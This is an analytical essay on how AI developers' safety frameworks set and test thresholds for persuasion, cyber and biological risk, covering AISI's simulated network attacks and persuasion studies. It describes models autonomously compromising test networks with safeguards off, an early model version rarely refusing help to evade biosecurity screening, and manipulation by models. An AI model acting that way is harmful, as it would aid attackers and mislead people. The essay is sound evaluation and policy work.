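OpenAI tried to set limits for persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI (2023) reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could remove almost all of that effort. It therefore defined each level by the human persuasion a model could match.

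| Level | What the model's persuasion would match |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | "A country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince "almost anyone" to act against their "natural interest" |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it rated High or lower. The company planned to test versions with and without safeguards, including some trained for the misuse being tested, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) as part of persuasion. It called its thresholds speculative.

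In the 2026 experiments, models were clearly more persuasive than the ordinary people in the Medium definition. But they were well short of Critical, since about half of the people who disagreed with them still did not support their position afterwards, and the issues were ordinary policy questions on which no one had to act against their own interest. The release decision, however, depended on the boundary between Medium and High, which is hard to test using the definition. A country-wide change agent might be a party leader, a famous preacher or a newspaper owner, whose influence comes largely from an audience and reputation that a model in a chat window doesn't have. A debating champion would be much easier to recruit, but beating one doesn't establish that a model could change a country.

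A direct test of the Critical level would also be unethical, because researchers would have to talk people into damaging their own lives. They could test small losses instead, but a method that persuades someone to give away a £1 bonus might not persuade her to give away her savings.

Google DeepMind bases its definition on consequences. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) says a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified. The change has to happen over the course of interactions with the model and must reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This covers more of what people fear than a contest with a human persuader does. Someone must also decide how large a change is substantial, which contexts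 count and how much harm is severe, and the definition gives no figures for any of these. Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

When Google DeepMind introduced the category in September 2025, a representative told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the comparison without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It didn't reach the alert threshold, the point at which the company would look more closely. Comparing the model with earlier ones is useful for spotting a trend, but the lack of a significant increase would be less reassuring if the earlier models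 were already dangerous, because the framework measures harm against a world without generative AI.

The company's experts picked the areas where severe harm from manipulation seemed least remote, and the studies tested for small changes in belief and behaviour there. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cause no real harm and only partly address the manipulation of whole groups or societies. They also did not test using a model to write material for an influence campaign, one of the more obvious ways to misuse it.

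Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for a model that reaches this threshold as for one that reaches its biological or cyber thresholds. It argues against stronger security on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. If this is right, a developer could reasonably learn partly from what happens after release, which would be reckless with a model that could help start an epidemic. But slow harm is easy to miss, particularly if nobody has agreed what to look for.

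### How persuasion compares with biology

Capability scores are better in biology than in persuasion, because an argument has no correct answer for a computer to mark and is persuasive only if it persuades somebody. Some automated tests instead measure whether a model is willing to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 four leading models tried to persuade users on controversial and conspiratorial topics almost every time they were asked, but less often on clearly harmful topics. A willing model may still be unconvincing. Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for people, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often with them than with real participants. The most promising shortcut may be the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in 2025 on 56,283 conversations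 to predict changes of mind. Using it to choose responses made some models more persuasive with real people, but it would need checking against new participants as models and arguments changed.

Effects on people are easier to measure in persuasion than in biology. The confidence interval for the AI's lead over ordinary online workers was three points wide, whereas the main result of the Active Site trial left open whether AI helped novices or held them back. Persuasion researchers can recruit thousands of participants online, and nearly everyone can complete the task. They can also observe a mild form of what they are worried about, a person changing her mind or giving up money, while biologists have to rely on harmless substitutes. But Vaccaro and colleagues include misinformation campaigns among the tasks that researchers can't ethically test in full, so persuasion research needs proxies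 too. Good experiments also take time, and the four in 2026 ran from October 2025 to May 2026, longer than a developer usually has before a release.

Harm estimates are uncertain for both biological misuse and persuasion, but for different reasons. Google DeepMind calls its estimates for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Yet almost everyone agrees that a deliberate epidemic would be a catastrophe, so people mostly disagree about how likely one is and how many people would die. With persuasion, two people could agree on every number in the referendum example and still disagree about whether a campaign that switched 80,000 votes with accurate arguments had done any harm.

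## Cyber: easy to test, hard to turn into a limit

Cyberattacks happen on computers, so testers can build a test network, tell a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. This is a serious problem for the premise that biological risk is easier to measure than cyber risk, as biosecurity specialists themselves point out. In a Financial Times article of September 2026, republished in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that "it's easy to detect a jump in cyber capabilities", whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said that "you can't test biology end to end", because no test can have a person build a real weapon.

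Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in biology, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested parts of the process in a laboratory. But a novice with perfect advice may still spoil the experiment. In cyber, the model can type the commands itself, and if it completes an attack alone, a user with few skills might only have to choose the target and state the goal. A capability score is therefore much better evidence of uplift in cyber than in biology, although the user would still have to get past the developer's safeguards.

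### How a simulated attack is scored

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Marking is simple, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. In a cyber range, the model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network of many computers. AISI divides the attack into steps and counts how many the model completes, so it can detect progress before any model finishes the attack.

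In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the new Anthropic model succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

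By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than one time in three. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is more convincing evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before.

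AISI also uses the challenges to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then compares the model's success rates on short and long tasks to find the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. These figures apply only to tasks like those in the test.

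If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown from H₀ to

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the earlier rate and about 94 minutes at the revised one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

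The estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of those released before Mythos Preview still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's separate tests of software engineering, a broader but related skill. Biology has no equally clear measure of progress. The virology test can rank models, but it doesn't provide a unit, such as hours of expert work, for describing how fast they are improving.

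### When every model passes

The May results also exposed a weakness in the time horizon. To find where success falls to 80%, testers need some tasks that the model fails. AISI had only six challenges that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit on how much text the models could process. If a model solves everything, testers can tell only that its horizon is longer than their longest task.

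AISI had set the limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task to compare old and new models on equal terms. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but results under it understate what the models can do. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected models to do better with more. An attacker with a large budget would have no reason to stop at either limit.

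AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it built harder ones. In December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has much stronger protections than the earlier ranges and that its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models' goal was to take control of the company's research systems, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

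Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI observed the Astra models testing hypotheses and building their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The gap between Sol and the two Astras is the kind of jump that Götting had in mind. But both Astras succeeded in every run, so the cyber range no longer distinguishes them by success rate. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%, and 11 in 11 with almost the same interval. AISI could still compare their speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These differences may matter more to an attacker than a slightly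 higher success rate, because a cheaper attack is easier to repeat.

Models still score well below the maximum on some tests. On the ExploitGym benchmark, OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

Biology question sets also saturate, but the more informative next step in biology is a laboratory trial, while in cyber it is another simulated network. Skilled people have to build the network, but a model can then attack it overnight.

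### From a break-in to severe harm

Some people doubt that high cyber scores are as alarming as they sound. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but its launch brought no catastrophe. That could be because OpenAI's safeguards worked, because criminals were slow to change their methods, or because the benchmarks leave out whatever makes real attacks difficult. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

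OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Control of one company's network falls far short of that threshold.

The harm is hard to estimate, first, because criminals and governments already attack computers at every scale, with and without AI. Suppose a country records about 10,000 serious break-ins a year, and the total usually rises or falls by 1,000 from year to year. If AI models caused 500 more, nobody could tell from the total. By contrast, a single deliberate epidemic would stand out, even if investigators never learned whether the culprit had used a chatbot.

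OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be "net new" to qualify as a Tracked Category, meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused the outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Few people would dispute that an amateur making a dangerous virus meets this test. In cyber, the change is often that a familiar attack becomes cheaper or more frequent, so someone has to decide how large that change must be to count as a new risk.

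A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, it said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had begun to release fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Defenders can also use models to detect and respond to intruders, as AISI and the NCSC have advised. An estimate of harm therefore has to subtract the attacks a model prevents from those it makes possible, and the result could be negative.

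Biological knowledge also helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders can't use it as quickly as they can in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people.

The damage from a software flaw can depend heavily on how quickly companies fix it. Suppose 1,000 companies use software with the same flaw, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every day until it installs the fix. If they all install it after one day, about ten will have had a break-in. If they wait 30 days, each company's chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and about 260 will have had one. The model and the flaw are the same in both cases. A developer can measure how well the model exploits the flaw, but it doesn't control how quickly other companies install the fix.

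This delay now matters more because models can turn published flaws into working attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could do this on its own, which leaves organisations less time to install patches. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told British organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That may be hard even for a well-run company and impossible for one that depends on old software.

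The early simulated ranges also had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on each computer, but no person or AI system watched for the intruder and responded. In a real company, a security team might notice an attack during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

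Other features of Zero Energy also made the models' task easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The test therefore shows much more about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two stages separately.

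Real networks can be weaker than the simulation, however. They have users who make mistakes and old equipment that nobody has updated. Zero Energy had neither, and Haigh thought it might be more secure than many real company networks. A developer can't reduce the score by a fixed amount to allow for the missing defenders, because the reduction would be large for a bank with a good security team, while the score might need to be raised for a badly run hospital.

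### OpenAI's thresholds in cyber and biology

OpenAI worded its cyber thresholds quite differently from its biological ones. The table compares the definitions in the 2025 framework.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High: who acts | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The model, which automates the work |
| High: compared with what | The tools of 2021 | "Existing bottlenecks" that limit the scale of cyber operations |
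| High: result | A known biological or chemical threat | Complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Critical: who acts | An expert with the model's help, or the model with laboratory equipment | The model with software tools |
| Critical: result | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production process for a regulated or new one | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a high-level goal |

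Both cyber thresholds describe what the model itself can do, whereas the biological High threshold concerns uplift to a person. Testers can observe a model's capabilities directly, which makes the cyber thresholds easier to test, but these thresholds leave out uplift to human attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that AI might give human attackers a massive boost before it automates their work. AISI's test also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

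The commentary also calls the High threshold "pretty vague". A "reasonably hardened" target could be a small firm that installs its updates or a bank with its own security staff. A model that could complete The Last Ones but not Zero Energy might fall on either side of the threshold. "Novice" is similarly vague in biology, but researchers there can at least recruit people with a stated level of education. There is no equivalent scale for how well a network is defended.

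OpenAI applied the thresholds anyway. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In response, the company began to plan as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the first High rating in cybersecurity, for GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The company chose this rating as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

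The commentary had described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high", but OpenAI declared that a model had reached it less than 17 months after publishing the definition. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical, based on evaluations from the previous few days (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

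In cyber, OpenAI went from doubt to a positive finding in 25 days. In biology, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 without definitive evidence, and its High rating for Astra was still a precaution more than a year later. The AISI results also fit OpenAI's cyber ratings of High for GPT-5.6 Sol and Critical for GPT-6 Astra, since Zero Energy, a test by a government body, later distinguished the two models. One range can't establish that a model could attack "many" critical systems, but Zero Energy comes close to the other criterion for Critical, which is that the model devises a new strategy against a hardened target when given a general goal.

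Deciding what should follow from the rating was harder. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August and strengthened its protections. It released the model two days after announcing the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features.

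The threshold therefore triggered more protection but did not prevent a release. Releasing with added protection may have been the right decision, particularly if defenders benefited. But to judge it, an outsider would need to know how often attackers could get past the protections and what they could do then. AISI's successful runs on Zero Energy don't show this, because the safeguards were off.

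### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no formal cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, and one for the automation of research. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 but did not add one for cyber.

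The policy contains no specific reason for this omission. Anthropic says in general terms that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophe. It addresses other dangers through its usage rules and other research. Anthropic may think that most cyberattacks are not catastrophic in this sense, but it does not argue this in the policy. It also requires its Risk Reports to state its criteria for choosing which risks to assess, so it could explain the omission there.

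Ease of measurement does influence another part of the policy. The threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. That is close to a streetlight argument, though Anthropic also expects current models to be suited to AI research and expects that research to speed up progress in the other fields. Ease of measurement can't easily explain the missing cyber threshold, since cyber ability is among the easiest to test.

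Anthropic has still acted on cyber risk without a threshold. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws. It gave early access to large technology, security and financial organisations, and to about 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems first. With a threshold, outsiders would have known in advance what level of ability would lead to such a decision.

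Cyber capability is easy to measure. Testers can run most of an attack, repeat it cheaply and detect a large improvement within days. They can't do any of this for the making of a biological weapon. The claim that cyber is hard to measure is partly right about harm estimates, because the damage depends on defenders, repairs and attackers' choices that no simulation includes. Even here, cyber has an advantage over biology, because companies and governments have long records of real break-ins, and the commentary on OpenAI's framework suggests that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse. A developer could then correct a bad estimate if it could still withdraw the model and the first serious attack was a small one.

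## Does measurability explain what developers prioritise?

Of biology, cyber and persuasion, cyber is the easiest risk to test on a computer and persuasion is the easiest to test on people. Anthropic's policy nevertheless has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyber, so the company doesn't simply put most effort where measurement is easiest. Ease of measurement could still influence developers less directly, for example by keeping some risks off their lists.

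### Signs of where the effort goes

No developer publishes a budget by risk area, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as which risks a company's safety framework covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four risk areas. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the researchers looked for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, biological weapons and cyberattacks each appeared in eleven, and manipulation appeared in two.

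However, a company can add a risk to its framework by writing a paragraph, and it may not do what it promised. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its test results.

OpenAI's framework also specifies what the company must do when a model reaches a threshold, and its written requirements are greatest for cyber. A model rated High in biology needs security controls, including protection against theft, and safeguards against malicious users. A model rated High in cyber needs both, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it widely in-house. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

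The share of a system card given to each risk is another sign of what the developer prioritises. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three headings for evaluations in biology and chemistry, two for cyber and two for self-improvement. Turner says the biological part fills pages 7 to 22. Counting headings is a crude measure, because one heading may cover a single test or a dozen. The extra heading in biology may also reflect doubt about the rating more than priority. OpenAI had rated both models Critical in cyber, so it had little reason to report separate tests for High, whereas in biology it reported tests for both levels.

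The imbalance is larger in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which has headings for eight biological tests and only one heading each for cyber and self-improvement. But OpenAI made Rosalind for life scientists, so biology was bound to dominate.

Anthropic's documents show how such counts can mislead. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in three areas, none of them cyber: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Yet in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four cyber tests and says there are others. Someone who counted only the tests under the policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic does little cyber testing.

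Developers also give time and access to outside testers. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and received the final report 18 days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers already covered the gap, but the testing still led to a repair and did more than produce numbers for a report.

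Information about staff is scarcer. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, drawing on the Financial Times, says that OpenAI made senior people in separate teams responsible for areas such as biology and cyber, but it gives no headcounts.

The largest single cost made public is the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, which concerns neither biology nor persuasion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts this overhead at about 20%. If the monitored work cost $1 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration, the extra 20% would be $200 million, or about a hundred times the cost of the Active Site laboratory trial. The example shows how little we can infer about spending from the number of tests.

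None of these signs clearly shows that OpenAI prioritises biology over cyber. The main questions are why it prioritises both so far above persuasion, and why Anthropic set thresholds for biology but not for cyber.

### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's 2025 framework provides the most direct evidence that measurability matters. Under it, OpenAI treats a risk as a Tracked Category only if the risk meets five written conditions, one of which is measurability.

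| Condition | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can create or find tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | A plausible scenario leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | The same kind of attacker could not cause the outcome at that scale and cost without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021 |
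| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it |

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework informed these conditions "in part". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi traces the last condition to Meta. OpenAI doesn't specify which others it borrowed.

A risk has to meet all five conditions, so OpenAI leaves out a severe risk that nobody can measure, but it doesn't include a risk just because it is easy to measure. Measurability can therefore help to explain why OpenAI leaves a risk out, but not why it chose biology. It could still increase the effort on biology indirectly, by reducing the number of risks that share the same staff. For example, a team of 60 people divided equally among six risks has ten for each, but if three risks fail the conditions, the other three get 20 each.

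OpenAI puts some of the risks that don't meet its criteria into what it calls Research Categories. These cover risks that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards against other risks. OpenAI promises to work on better tests for them, but has set no deadline. In the streetlight analogy, better tests would be additional lights, an option that Chomsky's defence of searching under the light leaves out.

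Biology might not meet the measurability condition if the condition is read literally. Models such as o3 have high virology scores, but novices in the Active Site trial showed no detectable benefit from AI in the main outcome, so it is doubtful that such scores "closely" track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI has kept biology on the list anyway, so in practice the condition seems to require only a reasonable proxy.

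Biology was a priority before developers had good evidence about uplift. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, which already covered biological weapons, along with cyberattacks, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI's trial with 100 biologists and students followed in January 2024, and the Active Site trial did not begin until June 2025. This order counts only mildly against the streetlight explanation, because OpenAI must already have been working on its own trial when it wrote the framework. The five conditions came later and can't have caused the original choice.

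OpenAI's three Tracked Categories may not last. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that it largely drafted in 2023. In November 2026, though, it was still rating models in the same three categories.

### Rival explanations

At least five other explanations could account for developers' priorities:

- Severity: developers concentrate on the risks that could kill the most people or do the most damage.
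- Irreversibility: they concentrate on harms that nobody could stop or repair once they had begun.
- Government demand: they cover the risks that laws and officials require them to cover.
- Shared advisers: they consult the same specialists and copy one another's policies.
- Ease of filtering: they prefer risks where they can block dangerous requests without losing many legitimate customers.

There is some documentary evidence that government demand and shared advisers influence what developers prioritise. OpenAI writes that its choice of risks draws on outside experts, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, and "relevant legal and policy mandates". It also acknowledges Meta's influence and says that two of its internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy. So the companies that list biology as a risk may not have reached that conclusion independently.

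Measurability and the other five explanations are all compatible with a high priority for biology. Cases where they predict different decisions are more useful for telling them apart.

### Risks that lost their place

OpenAI's first framework grouped nuclear and radiological weapons with biological and chemical ones. In 2025 the company made nuclear and radiological weapons a separate Research Category. It explained that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk "outside a classified context". If OpenAI prioritised risks by severity or irreversibility, we would expect nuclear weapons to have stayed on the main list, so measurability better explains the change.

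OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to measurement. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, so advice from a chatbot might add little to the danger. thezvi, who objects to much of the framework, accepted this change because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats. The case therefore partly supports the streetlight explanation.

The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved at the same time. Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Their trial came too late to show that OpenAI made a mistake in 2025, but it shows that researchers can test radiological risk with written plans, much as they do in biology.

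Cohere, a smaller developer, gives the plainest example of streetlight reasoning. It left out nuclear and radiological risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves without human control. Stelling and colleagues quote its justification, which was that studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". But a lack of good studies makes the size of a risk uncertain and doesn't show that the risk is small. Cohere also had the lowest overall score of the twelve companies (8%), so its reasoning may not be typical of developers that do more.

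Dangers that nobody has thought of yet are even harder to test for. OpenAI's first framework had a separate category for these "unknown unknowns". According to thezvi, under the 2025 version OpenAI would revise the framework once such dangers became known. No company in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored above 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. This fits the streetlight pattern well but can't explain a preference for biology over persuasion, since developers knew about both.

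Persuasion is the most important case because OpenAI removed it. OpenAI (2025) explained that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm rather than any difficulty of measurement.

thezvi looked for the condition that persuasion failed and concluded that only the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm could explain the removal. He has some sympathy for the requirement, since society can often deal with a slow harm after it starts. But he argues that persuasion may be an exception, because people whom a model had persuaded might no longer want to stop it.

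Two facts count against the idea that OpenAI dropped persuasion because it was hard to measure. If measurement had been the problem, OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons, but it didn't. Persuasion was also among the easier risks to study with people, even if nobody could agree how much persuasion was too much.

Measurement might still have played a part through the definition of severe harm, which is based on deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A manipulated election could do great damage without adding much to any of these totals. A developer that defines severity in easily counted units will tend to leave out harms that are hard to count, even if it never applies the measurability condition to them. This interpretation is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Stelling and colleagues criticise both OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria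 without explaining why each excluded risk fails them.

### Risks that kept or gained a place

AI self-improvement is difficult to measure, yet OpenAI tracks it. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Nobody has run that comparison with real assistants. One way to reach Critical is for a model to cut the time between generations of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter interval. thezvi estimates that at least three generations, and probably four or more, would pass before the company knew that it had reached this level, which he considers far too late. (OpenAI also has an earlier warning sign, a superhuman AI researcher.)

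OpenAI justified prioritising self-improvement by calling the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Irreversibility explains this choice better than measurability does. OpenAI is also better placed than outsiders to measure self-improvement, because it can watch its own researchers at work. Its assessments have distinguished between models, too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models released in July 2026 reached High. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did in November, while its sibling Sol did not.

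OpenAI had included self-improvement in a wider category, model autonomy. When it split that category in 2025, it demoted autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, saying that the threat models for this risk were not mature enough. thezvi disagreed and pointed to RepliBench, a new benchmark for this ability. But OpenAI's stated problem was the lack of a clear account of how harm would happen, which has more to do with plausibility than with measurement.

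OpenAI says it put biological tests before chemical ones because biological threats are more severe, but measurability predicts the same order, because biology has more tests. The WMDP benchmark, for example, has about three times as many questions on biology as on chemistry. But researchers may have written more biology questions because they considered biology more dangerous, so we can't tell from this case whether severity or measurability explains the order.

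In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger set of safeguards as a precaution. Its tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but Anthropic could not rule it out. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in 2025 and to Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026.

If developers acted only on what they could measure, Anthropic would have waited for a clearer result. Severity explains its decision better, because a careful company should require less proof when the possible outcome is worse. But the tests were still necessary, because their results gave Anthropic its reason for doubt. A rule of acting when in doubt applies only to risks that already have a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI could not have ruled out with much confidence that one of its models had the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent",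 but it had just dropped that threshold, so the doubt had no consequences.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Both companies could read the same research and recruit the same kinds of participants, so measurability doesn't readily explain their opposite decisions. It may have influenced when Google DeepMind added the category, since the company introduced new tests on people at the same time. Google DeepMind might also have judged the harm more severe, or expected regulators to ask about it.

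OpenAI's documents provide a better test of government demand. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI describes as focused on "specific regulatory obligations", covers cyber, all four kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework OpenAI designed for itself leaves out manipulation, even though the company had the same tests available for both. The obvious explanation is that regulators asked OpenAI to cover manipulation. OpenAI may still spend little on it, because a company can meet a reporting duty with modest work.

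### Cyber after the summer of 2026

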